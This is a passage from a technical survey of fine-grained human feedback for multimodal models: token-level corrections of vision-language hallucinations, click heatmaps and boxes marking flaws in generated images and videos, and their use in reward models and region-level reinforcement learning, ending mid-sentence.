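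If an annotator corrects 8 tokens in a 64-token response and all tokens have equal weight, the corrected tokens make up 8/64 of the total weight, or 12.5 percent. If each corrected token has a weight of 5 and the others keep a weight of 1, the corrected tokens make up 40/(56 + 40), or 42 percent.

These percentages overstate how much the weighting changes training. In ordinary DPO, the terms for the words before the first correction cancel exactly. Later unchanged words follow slightly different text, but their terms should still mostly cancel. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the corrected words even without extra weight.

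### How much the corrections contributed

In the team's own human evaluation, 55.5 percent of the trained model's responses contained a hallucination, compared with 74.7 percent for Muffin and 72.6 percent for LLaVA-RLHF. The paper's headline figure, a 34.8 percent reduction, covers only responses with invented or wrong objects. For all types of hallucination, the rate was 26 percent lower than Muffin's.

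Yu and colleagues made two other changes, unrelated to preferences. They fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a dataset of images paired with short questions and human answers, and stopped cropping images at random during training. A random crop can remove an object that the accompanying text mentions, which trains the model to describe objects that aren't in the image.

Their ablations help separate these effects. The human evaluation used 146 responses, so the percentages convert easily into counts:

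| Version | Responses with any hallucination | With an object error (%) | With a position error (%) | With a number error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 109 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuned on VQAv2 only | 95 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Corrections added, ordinary DPO | 84 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Corrections added, weighted DPO | 81 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| The same, but with image cropping | 87 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

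Fine-tuning on VQAv2 accounts for 14 of the 28 responses that no longer contained a hallucination, the corrections for 11 and the extra weight for 3. (The VQAv2 version probably also left out cropping, since its accuracy on VQAv2 matches that of the full model.) The corrections had their clearest effect on object errors, which they cut by more than a third, while fine-tuning on VQAv2 did not reduce them. The weighting reduced position errors but increased number errors, so there is little evidence that it helped overall.

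On a second test with 96 mostly short questions, VQAv2 contributed even more. It reduced the number of responses with hallucinations from 66 to 56, and the corrections and weighting together reduced it to 50. LLaVA-1.5, which had no preference training, also had 50.

The comparison between 1,400 corrections and LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 whole-response labels is much less informative than it first appears, because the two projects used different base models, training methods and additional data. LLaVA-1.5 already beat LLaVA-RLHF in the main human evaluation, where LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 61.0 percent of its responses.

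Yu and colleagues ran a fairer test by replacing their corrections with 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's preference labels while keeping the same base model. They needed only 200 corrections to reach about the same hallucination rate, and the rate continued to fall as they added more. Annotators rewrote an average of 2.65 segments per response, so 200 corrections involved about 530 rewrites. This is far fewer than 2,200 choices, but each rewrite probably took longer than marking a preference.

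Even this test had a second difference. The corrections were edits of Muffin's own responses, while LLaVA-RLHF's labels compared responses from another model. Corrections also seem to be less useful with a different model. When Yu and colleagues applied their data and method to LLaVA, the share of responses with hallucinations fell by only 5.9 percent in relative terms, and the number of hallucinations fell by 13.8 percent.

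The source of a response also matters. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, which was much better than the model at describing images. The model then mentioned many more objects, and the share of its responses with hallucinations rose from 55.5 to 75.3 percent. It had apparently learned to give details that it couldn't reliably recognize in images.

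### When a correction is too unfamiliar

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO struggles to learn a corrected response if the model would almost never have written it. The loss rewards a large increase in the response's probability relative to the reference model, even if that probability is still tiny.

Suppose the reference model gives "blue" a probability of 1 in 10,000 after "She holds a", and training raises it to 1 in 100. With β at 0.5, this change alone creates a reward gap of 2.3. The pair's weight in the next update then falls from 0.50 to 0.09, so learning slows while the model still almost never writes "blue". Training would also make "red" less likely, but the model might then write some other word instead of "blue".

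Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that DPO can never learn a response whose probability under the reference model is close to zero. That is true if the probability is exactly zero, but language models give every token some probability. The practical problem is slow learning. Their measurements support this, since ordinary DPO left the average log probability per token almost unchanged across 200 heavily revised responses.

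They therefore fine-tune the model on corrected responses before starting DPO. GPT-4V wrote the corrections for their 4,800 examples, and the fine-tuning data also included reference answers from an existing dataset. The results for LLaVA-1.5-13B are on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions that also measures how many of the objects in an image a description covers:

| Training | Responses with a hallucination (%) | Objects covered (%) |
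|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| RLHF-V, 1,400 human corrections | 25.1 | 46.1 |
| DPO on GPT-4V corrections | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4V corrections and reference answers | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| The same fine-tuning, then DPO | 12.8 | 48.3 |

The human corrections reduced hallucinations, but the descriptions' object coverage was also 5.8 points lower. This fits the suspicion that corrections teach a model to leave things out. However, the RLHF-V figures come from another paper's evaluation, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

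Fine-tuning without any preference training reduced hallucinations and increased coverage. A corrected response gives the model an example to imitate, which a span label alone doesn't. The DPO stage then nearly halved the remaining hallucination rate but reduced coverage somewhat. This stage included extra loss terms that train the model to use the image, so the further reduction in hallucinations didn't come only from the corrections.

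Yang and colleagues also gave more weight to sentences whose errors were more severe or came from misreading the image. Removing both sets of weights raised the hallucination rate from 12.8 to 14.6 percent for this model and from 11.6 to 12.6 percent for a smaller one. As in RLHF-V, most of the benefit remained without the weighting.

### Human corrections and newer training methods

Whole-response labels have not done as well with ordinary DPO. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 human preferences. The hallucination rate fell from 36.4 to 33.7 percent on AMBER but rose from 54.7 to 58.3 percent on Object HalBench, which checks descriptions for objects that aren't in the image. RLHF-V's 1,400 corrections produced a larger drop on AMBER, but the model was bigger and lost more coverage.

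Part of the weakness came from how DPO used the labels. Qiu and colleagues used two existing models to estimate how easy it was to tell the winner from the loser in each pair, then changed the loss to limit how far easy pairs could move the policy away from the reference model. With this change, training on the same 10,000 labels reduced the hallucination rates to 27.6 percent on AMBER and 48.0 percent on Object HalBench, without any span annotations.

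A corrected copy and its original usually form a hard pair in this sense, because they differ in only a few words. To see whether hard pairs are more useful, Qiu and colleagues divided a separate, automatically generated dataset into four groups by estimated difficulty and trained a model on each. When CLIP estimated the difficulty, training on the hardest group lowered the Object HalBench rate to 41.3 percent and training on the easiest lowered it to 52.7. But when a vision-language model made the estimates, the figures were 46.7 and 46.3. The value of hard pairs therefore depends on what makes them hard, and some may simply have wrong labels.

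*RLHF-V*'s corrections appear to do much less for newer models. In a comparison in *P²-DPO* (2026), DPO on this data changed most of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's benchmark scores by little more than a point, and the largest change was about three points. One likely reason is that the annotators corrected the mistakes of a 2023 model, and Qwen2.5-VL may not make many of the same ones. The experiment doesn't show how much Qwen2.5-VL would gain from human corrections of its own responses.

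*Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (2025) narrows the training target further. It argues that conventional preference learning fails mainly because models learn irrelevant signals from whole responses, and it proposes training on the false part, its correction and the relevant region of the image. In the umbrella example, the model would train on "red", "blue" and the pixels around the woman's hand.

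Developers also use human corrections for problems other than hallucination. The preference data for *MindGPT-4ov* (2025) includes corrections of overly long replies, stilted phrasing and redundant information, while a separate automatic process produces its data on hallucinations. Style corrections can lose some of the advantage that Yu and colleagues wanted, because an annotator who shortens a rambling answer may change its wording throughout instead of in a few isolated places.

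### Human span labels for current models

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on span labelling. Its dataset, SHEEP, has 18,400 responses from five vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and 1,600 that people wrote with deliberate errors. The responses are in English, French, Italian and Chinese. Three annotators labelled each response, choosing among invention, mischaracterization, misread text, miscounting and other errors. SHEEP tests hallucination detectors, so it shows how well people can mark current models' errors but not how much a policy would learn from the marks.

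The guidelines address several problems in earlier datasets. Annotators should mark only the fewest characters that would need to change to make the answer correct. They shouldn't mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like", but they should still check the claim that follows. A statement that the image can't confirm, such as which country a generic beach is in, counts as a hallucination, but an omission doesn't.

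Even with these rules, annotators often disagreed about whether a response contained any hallucination. Mickus and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.41 for randomly selected model responses, which, with two possible answers, means that a pair of annotators agreed about 70 percent of the time. For the responses with deliberate errors, the figure was 0.57, or about 78 percent.

The annotators agreed less on the exact location of errors. The researchers measured this by dividing the number of characters that both annotators marked by the number that at least one marked. If one annotator marks "red" and the other marks "red umbrella", the overlap is 3 of 12 characters, or 0.25. Average overlap across the five models ranged from 0.32 for Qwen3-VL to 0.45 for InternVL3. Requiring the annotators to choose the same type of error as well lowered the range to 0.24–0.33.

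In one French example, three annotators differed widely in how much text they marked. The model was asked what the black sheep in a picture was doing, and it replied that the sheep was grazing. All three marked the words for "black sheep" as an invention, but one marked four short phrases in the reply, another two longer stretches, and the third the whole text. When the subject of a description is false, it's unclear how much of the rest is a separate error.

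The dataset keeps these disagreements. As *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026) explains, each character has a probability of 0.33, 0.67 or 1.00, depending on whether one, two or three annotators marked it. A reward model could use these values to penalize "red" more than "umbrella" if all three annotators marked "red" and only one marked "umbrella". M-HalDetect's merged sentence labels would be the same for a disputed error as for an obvious one.

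In the English training data, 74.7 percent of responses have at least one marked span. This figure doesn't measure how often current models make errors in ordinary descriptions, because one annotator's mark is enough for a response to count, many of the questions were designed to provoke mistakes, and the researchers used a model to select about half of the model responses for likely or rare hallucinations. Mischaracterization accounts for 44.1 percent of the spans and invention for 40.4 percent, so a test that checks only for nonexistent objects would miss a large share of the errors.

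Having people write the errors could make span labels easier to collect, since the writer knows where the error is. Human-written responses were also useful for testing. Mickus and colleagues had ten vision-language models classify errors, and the models' performance on human-written responses correlated at 0.71 to 0.92 with their performance on responses from each of the five source models. However, annotators didn't always agree with the writers about the errors. A good test set also may not be a good training set, because corrections are more useful for training a policy when they address mistakes it actually makes.

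Mickus and colleagues tried to detect spans automatically by adapting HalluShift++, which looks for signs of hallucination in a model's internal activity, and training it to classify each token. On randomly selected responses, it found 67 percent of the tokens that annotators had marked, but annotators had marked only 18 percent of the tokens it flagged. A token-level reward from a detector this imprecise would mostly penalize words that no annotator had marked. *SpanCalib-VLM* (2026) describes a trade-off between the two main alternatives. Vision-language models that write out the false spans match human spans well but are overconfident and can take up to 23 seconds per response. Token classifiers are faster and give better-calibrated probabilities, but they mark spans too conservatively.

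## Marking regions of a generated image

Annotators show where a generated image fails by pointing at a spot or drawing around it. In 2023, Liang and colleagues had people mark about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic this way, creating the RichHF-18K dataset. Several later projects have trained on it or compared their own methods with it.

### From clicks to a heatmap

An annotator reads the prompt, examines the picture and clicks on every place that looks implausible or contradicts the prompt, marking the two kinds of problem separately. Each click represents a disk with a radius of 1/20 of the image height, which covers about 0.8 percent of a square picture, so a few clicks can cover a flaw of almost any shape. The researchers chose clicks over boxes because clicking is much faster.

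The annotator then selects the prompt words that the image misrepresents or leaves out. Finally, the annotator rates plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality on five-point scales. These ratings come last so that they take the marked faults into account.

Three people label each picture. The researchers average the three sets of scores, take a majority vote on each word, and average the disks into a heatmap with values from 0 to 1. Suppose three annotators notice the violinist's sixth finger in a picture 1,000 pixels high, where each disk has a radius of 50 pixels. They all click at the same height, at 600, 630 and 670 pixels from the left edge. Along that line, the heatmap has these values:

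| Pixels from the left edge | Disks covering this stretch | Heatmap value |
|---|---|---|
| 550–580 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 580–620 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 620–650 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 650–680 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 680–720 | 1 | 0.33 |

The marked stretch is 170 pixels wide, though the finger might be only 30. If the third annotator had missed the finger, the highest value would be 0.67. The values therefore measure how many annotators marked a spot, not how bad the flaw is. A slightly bent finger that every annotator marks gets a higher value than a badly warped chimney that only one marks.

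The work took 27 annotators about 3,000 hours, or roughly 200 seconds per person per picture. For about 85 percent of the pictures, the three annotators' scores differed by no more than one point. The annotators tended to mark more faces and hands than necessary, partly because people look there first, and the researchers had to keep reminding them to be less picky.

### Where is a missing sunset?

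If the prompt asks for a violinist in a red coat and the coat in the image is blue, the annotator marks both the word "red" and the coat. When a requested object is missing, such as a sunset, the image has no region to mark, and the RichHF-18K guidelines tell annotators to mark only the word. They give the same instruction when the number or position of objects is wrong.

A blank misalignment heatmap can mean either that the picture matches the prompt or that it leaves out something important. A model trained on these heatmaps has to predict a blank one for some of the worst omissions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to label absent objects and suspect that this makes their misalignment heatmaps noisier.

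A newer dataset, SDG-30K, handles omissions differently. In *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had annotators draw boxes around faults and mark missing objects with boxes too. This works reasonably well for a missing hat, which has an obvious place on someone's head, but less well for a missing sunset, which could be anywhere in the sky. This difficulty may partly explain why the boxes for mismatches with the prompt cover, on average, almost ten times the area of the boxes for visual flaws.

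### Predicting heatmaps, scores and words

Liang and colleagues trained one model to predict all of these labels. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, and a transformer processes them together with the words of the prompt, comparing each part of the picture with each word. One set of layers then enlarges the grid into a heatmap, and another reduces it to a score. A text decoder copies the prompt and adds a marker after each word that the picture misrepresents.

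The training loss is a weighted sum of three errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_h \sum_{m} \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \big(\hat{h}_{m,p} - h_{m,p}\big)^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{k} \big(\hat{s}_k - s_k\big)^2 - \lambda_w \sum_{t} \log \pi(w_t \mid w_{<t}, x, y)$$

Here h is the human value at each of the P pixels of heatmap m, s is the human score for quality k, and a hat marks the model's prediction. The last term is the usual token-by-token loss for predicting the marked-up prompt w. No term compares two pictures, so the model learns ratings and locations directly, without the Bradley–Terry loss.

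In the better of two versions, the researchers add the name of the required output, such as "implausibility heatmap", to the prompt. The model can then process the same picture differently for each task. This raised the correlation between predicted and human heatmaps of implausible regions from 0.43 to 0.56. The better version had these results on the test set:

| Prediction | Agreement with human labels |
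|---|---|
| Plausibility score | correlation 0.69 |
| Aesthetics score | correlation 0.60 |
| Overall score | correlation 0.58 |
| Score for match to the prompt | correlation 0.47 |
| Heatmap of implausible regions | correlation 0.56 |
| Heatmap of misaligned regions | correlation 0.21 |
| Misrepresented words | F1 of 44 |

The F1 combines precision and recall. Annotators had marked 61 percent of the words the model flagged (precision), but the model flagged only 34 percent of the words annotators had marked (recall).

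The gap between the two heatmaps probably comes partly from the loss. Under squared error, the best prediction for an uncertain pixel is its average value. If one annotator clicked one of ten equally likely places, the heatmap has a value of 0.33 at that place, but the best prediction is 0.033 at all ten, so the predicted heatmap is faint everywhere. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in ImageDoctor, which was trained on RichHF-18K. Even when any value above 0.10 counted as a detection, ImageDoctor flagged a mismatch in only 14 percent of the test pictures that had one. Their own detector, trained on the SDG-30K boxes and not on RichHF-18K, flagged 50 percent.

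A plain image network without the prompt as input did nearly as well as the full model on implausible regions, with a correlation of 0.51. This makes sense, because a flaw such as a sixth finger can usually be recognized without the prompt. The same kind of network reached only 0.11 on the score for how well the image matches the prompt.

PickScore, which was trained on choices between whole images, had a correlation of 0.01 with the human plausibility ratings. The comparison is somewhat unfair because PickScore was trained to compare images made from the same prompt, and this test compares images across prompts. Still, the low correlation suggests that its scores carry little information about plausibility.

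Liang and colleagues compared their model with different networks, so none of these comparisons shows whether the region labels improved the predicted scores. Testing this would require training the same network on the scores alone.

### Selecting pictures and repainting them

To test whether the predictions could improve an image generator, Liang and colleagues used Muse, which has a different design from the Stable Diffusion models that made the training images. Muse generated eight pictures for each of 12,564 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers kept the picture with the highest predicted plausibility if its score passed a threshold, then fine-tuned Muse on the pictures they kept. Six people compared the original and fine-tuned versions on 100 new prompts. They judged the fine-tuned version more plausible in 52 percent of comparisons, less plausible in 17 percent, and about equal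 in the rest.

This is a clear improvement, but the selection used only the plausibility score and did not directly use the heatmaps. The researchers also compared the result only with the original Muse, so a scoring model trained without region labels might have done just as well.

"Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation" uses its heatmaps to repaint images. It turns the predicted implausible regions into a mask, has Muse repaint the masked area several times, and keeps the version with the highest predicted plausibility. The paper shows improved examples, including a baseball and a house, but doesn't measure how often repainting helps.

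*EditRefiner* (Xu, Duan et al., 2026) provides such measurements for edited images. For its dataset, EditFHF-15K, annotators drew a box around each object with a flaw and placed at least one disk on the flaw itself, using the same radius as RichHF-18K. If a hand had a sixth finger, for example, they might draw a box around the hand and place a disk on the extra finger. The 15,287 images have about 60,000 regions with visual flaws and 80,000 where the edit didn't follow the instruction.

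Their system predicts the flawed regions, describes what is wrong, has an editing model correct the masked area, and scores the result to decide whether to continue. The researchers also tested a version that only wrote a diagnosis, without regions. The scores below are from GEdit-Bench, an outside benchmark:

| Editing model | Original edit | Diagnosis without regions | One round with regions | Full system |
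|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 7.94 | 7.95 | 8.19 | 8.31 |
| NanoBanana | 8.01 | 8.09 | 8.24 | 8.43 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 7.80 | 7.84 | 8.04 | 8.11 |

A diagnosis without regions helped very little. A single round with regions improved all three models much more, so the gain didn't depend on repeated attempts. These results are better evidence that locations help than the Muse experiment is, although they concern repairing a finished image rather than training a reward model or a policy.

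When Xu and colleagues retrained the RichHF model on their data, its heatmaps had a correlation of 0.47 with human heatmaps of visual flaws and 0.43 with those of failed edits. The second figure is twice the RichHF-18K result for misaligned regions. An editing instruction usually concerns something visible in the original picture, so the annotator has a place to mark even if the edit never happened. But the team also blurred the disks when averaging them, and smoother heatmaps may be easier to match.

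### Boxes around edits

For SFReward-14K, Yang and colleagues also collected region labels on edited images, but their boxes only mark the areas to be judged. Experts drew a box around each area that an edit affected, whether or not the edit succeeded, and gave it a name, such as "person's shirt".

The judgments came from Gemini 3 Pro, which received both pictures, the instruction and the named boxes. It gave each region two scores from 0 to 25, one for following the instruction and one for leaving everything else in the region alone. It also scored the background and the whole edit, with a short reason for each region. Automatic checks removed badly formatted outputs, and people then audited the results. The final dataset has 14,276 edits with an average of 2.3 regions each. (The paper gives a retention rate of 98.75 percent, but 14,276 of the 16,465 edits initially collected is 87 percent.)

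The reward model, SFReward, is a copy of Qwen3-VL-8B fine-tuned to write out all of this as structured text, including the boxes. In the paper's example, the instruction is to make a man's shirt red and add a tree. The output gives these scores:

| Part of the picture | Follows the instruction | Preserves the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 22 | 20 |
| Tree | 18 | 15 |
| Background | – | 21 |
| Whole edit | 20 | 18 |

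The written reasons include slight distortion at the shirt's collar and an unnatural blend between the tree and the sky. In a separate output, SFReward scores the picture 22 for naturalness and 20 for freedom from artifacts.

To rank edits on a benchmark, Yang and colleagues reduce these scores to one number. They multiply the lower of the two whole-edit scores by the lower of the two picture-quality scores and take the square root. In this example, the result is √(18 × 20) = 19.0, before division by a constant. The shirt and tree scores aren't in the formula, so they can affect the result only indirectly, through what the model learned in training or because the model generates them before the whole-edit scores. They are used more directly in reinforcement learning, where each region can have its own reward.

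### Boxes or teacher?

Yang and colleagues tested the region annotation by training a second model on the same data source with only the original whole-image annotations. They evaluated both on two benchmarks of image judgments:

| Model | EditReward-Bench, overall | Following instructions | Consistency | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no fine-tuning | 0.562 | 0.419 | 0.243 | 0.419 |
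| Whole-image annotations only | 0.699 | 0.627 | 0.514 | 0.583 |
| Region annotations added (SFReward) | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.621 | 0.615 |

Region annotation raised the overall scores by 0.061 and 0.032. Whole-image annotations added 0.137 and 0.164, most of the improvement over the original model. Region annotation raised consistency by 0.107 but instruction following by only 0.021, which fits a dataset with separate questions about preservation in each region and in the background. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the score for single-image edits rose from 0.591 to 0.629, but the multi-image score barely changed.

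This is one of the few experiments in the field that adds region labels while keeping the images the same. But people supplied only the boxes and names, while Gemini 3 Pro supplied about five region scores per edit, a background score and several written reasons. The second model had none of these, so some of SFReward's advantage may come from learning from more of a strong teacher's output. That share would be larger if the original whole-image annotations came from a weaker source than Gemini 3 Pro.

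Written explanations can produce gains of this size without boxes. In *MM-RLHF*, training on expanded reasons raised pairwise accuracy by ten points, although on only 170 pairs. To isolate the human contribution, Yang and colleagues would need to compare their model with two others, one trained on equally detailed Gemini judgments of the whole image and one trained on region judgments with model-drawn boxes. If their model beat both, that would show the experts' work improved the results. The existing ablation supports only the combination of boxes, scores and reasons.

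An experiment on video comes closer to isolating the effect of the boxes. In *CaC*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to find brief or small faults in generated videos, such as a shoe that deforms for a few frames. Forty annotators and ten reviewers marked when each fault occurs, what type it is and where it appears in each frame. The model scans the whole video for a suspicious time window, then examines that window at twice the frame rate and draws boxes around the fault. After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning rewards the model for a correct verdict and for matching the annotators' time windows, fault types and boxes.

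Wang and colleagues removed one of these rewards at a time and measured how often the model correctly classified videos as normal or faulty:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All rewards | 81.7 |
| No reward for matching boxes | 71.6 |
| No reward for matching fault types | 71.0 |
| No reward for matching time windows | 62.9 |
| No reinforcement learning at all | 67.4 |

Rewarding overlap with human boxes clearly helped, even though the final verdict is only "normal" or "abnormal". Naming the type of fault helped about as much as locating it within the frame. But the drops from removing each reward don't measure each label's contribution. They add up to almost 40 points, while reinforcement learning as a whole added only 14, and removing the time-window reward left the model worse than it was without reinforcement learning. Removing one reward probably also upset the balance among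 the others. Every version in the table had already learned from the boxes during fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would do without them.

The finished CaC model scores a video by the probability of "normal" relative to "abnormal", and this score helped select videos with fewer faults. Experts found faults in 29.0 percent of the videos from Wan-2.1-1.3B. Choosing the best of five with UnifiedReward, a general-purpose reward model, lowered this to 25.3 percent, and choosing by the average of the UnifiedReward and CaC scores lowered it to 21.6 percent.

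### What people draw and what models write

Other recent datasets divide the work in much the same way as SFReward-14K. People show where a fault or an edit is, and a model writes the longer explanation or assigns the grade. *Skyra* (2025), a project on recognizing AI-generated videos, follows the same pattern:

| Dataset | What people supply | What a model adds |
|---|---|---|
| SFReward-14K | Boxes and names for edited areas | Scores and reasons, which people audit |
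| EditFHF-15K | Boxes and disks on flaws, overall ratings | Draft descriptions, which people revise |
| SDG-30K | Boxes, fault types, short descriptions | Longer descriptions, reasoning, importance scores |
| Wang and colleagues' videos | Time windows, boxes, fault types, reasons | Step-by-step reasoning |
| *Skyra* | Times, boxes, artifact types, short explanations | Step-by-step reasoning |

Having a model write the explanations saves annotators a lot of writing, but the model can influence which human labels are kept. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an explanation for each faulty video and check it against the human annotation. They discarded a video if the explanation and annotation still didn't match after five rounds, since the fault might be too hard to see or the annotator might be wrong. Some of the discarded videos may have contained subtle faults that people notice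 and models miss.

A model's grades can also differ from people's. In SDG-30K, Gemini 3 Pro rated how much each fault matters on a scale from 1 to 100. When people sorted 500 of the same faults into five importance levels, they matched the model's level in 64.8 percent of cases and came within one level in 97.2 percent. The model's ratings are probably good enough to tell a severe fault, such as a ruined face, from a minor one, such as a smudged leaf, but less reliable for ranking two moderate faults.

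Some projects collect more precise outlines. For *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026), annotators drew polygons around 18,202 flaws in pictures from 13 image generators. Three people then rated each one as clear, ambiguous or not a flaw, so doubt about whether it is a flaw is recorded separately from its shape. The dataset is meant for detecting AI-generated images, but its labels could in principle also train a reward model.

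Outlining a fault in every frame of a video would take far too long, so annotators use shortcuts. *GeneVA* (2025) automatically fills in the boxes that annotators draw around faults for the frames in between, and limits annotators to five faults per video to encourage them to report the most noticeable ones. In *BrokenVideos* (2025), annotators outline a fault with the help of a segmentation model, and a tracking tool carries the outline into other frames. Because of the five-fault limit, unmarked areas in *GeneVA* may still contain faults, so a developer who rewards a generator for those areas may be rewarding faults.

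### How well people agree on a box

Zhang and colleagues argue that heatmaps made from clicks reflect the size of the disk drawn around each click rather than the extent of the fault, and that they can't attach a reason to an individual fault. If a hand has six fingers and a melted ring, the disks merge. For SDG-30K, they therefore asked annotators to draw a tight box around each fault and label it with a type and a short description, such as "left hand has six fingers". The dataset contains 30,096 pictures from four recent generators, including FLUX.2-dev. Annotation took about 1,085 hours, or 130 seconds per picture, compared with about 600 seconds for RichHF-18K's three annotators combined.

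Annotators also draw boxes inconsistently. Sixteen new annotators labelled the test pictures again, and the researchers counted two boxes as a match if the area they shared was at least half the area they covered together. By this fairly strict standard, two boxes of the same height, each 100 pixels wide and offset horizontally by 40 pixels, don't match, because they share only 60 pixels of a combined width of 140, or 43 percent. The F1 between the two sets of annotations was only 0.28 for visual flaws and 0.41 for mismatches with the prompt. Lowering the required overlap to 10 percent raised these scores to just 0.46 and 0.56, so people often marked different faults. They agreed much better on whether a picture had a visual flaw at all, with an F1 of 0.79.

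The boxes for mismatches are much larger, and large boxes are easier to match. This may explain why agreement is higher on mismatches, despite the poor RichHF-18K heatmaps.

The paper treats human agreement as an upper limit for its detector, which scored 0.26 on visual flaws and 0.39 on mismatches, but a detector can exceed human agreement by learning habits of the original annotators that the new annotators didn't share. One version of the detector scored 0.29 on visual flaws, slightly above the human figure.

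Human labels helped most in teaching the detector when to report no flaws. On pictures where the annotators had found no visual flaw, GPT-5.4 reported none in 12 percent of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 8 percent. A detector fine-tuned on SDG-30K reported none in 70 percent, close to the new annotators' 77 percent. Reinforcement learning then improved its boxes slightly but lowered this figure to 56 percent. A reward based on such a detector would penalize many good regions, and would penalize more if the detector were trained without human-labeled examples of clean pictures.

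### From one dataset to another

Even a detector that works well on its own dataset may not work on another. Du, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *VIEScore2*, tested several models on six datasets by dividing each picture into a 16 × 16 grid. They counted the cells that both the model and the annotators had marked, divided by the cells that either had marked, and averaged this overlap across pictures with faults. VIEScore2, their own model, learned from several sources, including RichHF-18K and PAL4VST. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, with instructions but no additional training:

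| Test set | RichHF model | SDG-30K detector | GPT-5.6 Sol | VIEScore2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RichHF-18K | 0.285 | 0.140 | 0.156 | 0.299 |
| PAL4VST | 0.105 | 0.115 | 0.141 | 0.335 |
| SDG-30K | 0.068 | 0.137 | 0.078 | 0.102 |
| AbHuman | 0.141 | 0.253 | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| HAD | 0.164 | 0.154 | 0.211 | 0.197 |
| SynthScars | 0.172 | 0.222 | 0.186 | 0.234 |

The RichHF model's overlap with human labels fell from 0.285 on its own dataset to between 0.068 and 0.172 on the five other datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol had higher overlap on all five. Combining sources improved VIEScore2's results on its training datasets, but its overlap with human labels on SDG-30K was still only about 0.1.

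Some of this reflects differences in labelling rather than in the models' ability to detect flaws. A disk, a tight box and a pixel-level mask of the same finger cover different cells, and each project defines faults differently. Annotators' habits can also carry over to the model. Zhang and colleagues observed that ImageDoctor often highlights normal faces and hands, possibly because RichHF-18K has excess marks on them. The generators also differ. Annotators found at least one visual flaw in about 93 percent of the RichHF-18K test pictures, which came mostly from Stable Diffusion models, and in about 59 percent of the newer pictures in SDG-30K. A developer who wants region rewards for a current generator would therefore probably need at least some human labels on that generator's pictures.

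## Using region scores in reinforcement learning

To improve the generator itself, a developer has to use region scores to update its weights. Most recent work does this by modifying the reinforcement learning method from *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which uses one score per picture.

### One number for the whole picture

Many current image generators use flow matching, in which the model follows a fixed path from noise to picture, so the same starting noise always produces the same picture. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate variations and requires the probability of each one. Liu and colleagues therefore add random noise at every denoising step and adjust the step so that the overall distribution of pictures stays the same. Each step then follows a Gaussian distribution, whose probabilities are easy to compute.

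For each prompt, the generator makes a group of G pictures and a reward model scores them. The advantage of picture i shows how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Training then maximizes

$$\mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\big(q_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(q_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

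Here q is the policy ratio, which is the probability of denoising step t under the current model divided by its probability under the model that made the picture. Training makes the step more likely if the advantage A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a small fraction in one update. A is the same for every position in the picture and every denoising step.

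A model can still learn a lot of detail from this coarse signal. The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts in the style of GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. The model's GenEval score rose from 63 to 95 percent. In a separate experiment, its accuracy at writing requested text on signs rose from 59 to 92 percent. Without the KL penalty, the GenEval score was just as high, but an automatic image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, the quality score fell only to 4.01.

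### What a tie hides

Suppose the instruction is to make a violinist's coat red and add a cat to the roof. Picture A scores 9 for the coat and 3 for the cat, and picture B scores 3 and 9. Both average 6, so both advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from the pair. If the coat scores and cat scores are normalized separately, each set has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. Picture A then gets an advantage of +1 for the coat and −1 for the cat, and picture B gets the opposite.

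Larger groups rarely tie exactly, but they can give some regions the wrong signal. If picture C scores 9 on both edits, the advantages become:

| Picture | Coat score | Cat score | Whole-image advantage | Coat advantage | Cat advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | −0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| B | 3 | 9 | −0.71 | −1.41 | +0.71 |
| C | 9 | 9 | +1.41 | +0.71 | +0.71 |

Training with whole-image advantages makes the generator less likely to produce A's well-executed coat because the cat beside it failed. Such errors partly average out over many groups, so region scores should mainly help the generator learn more from each batch.

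### From region scores to weight updates

SpatialFlow-GRPO, the method for image editing by Yang and colleagues, uses their reward model SFReward, which learned from edits with human-drawn boxes and scores by Gemini 3 Pro. For each edited picture, SFReward predicts named boxes and scores them. The reward for region r of picture i is

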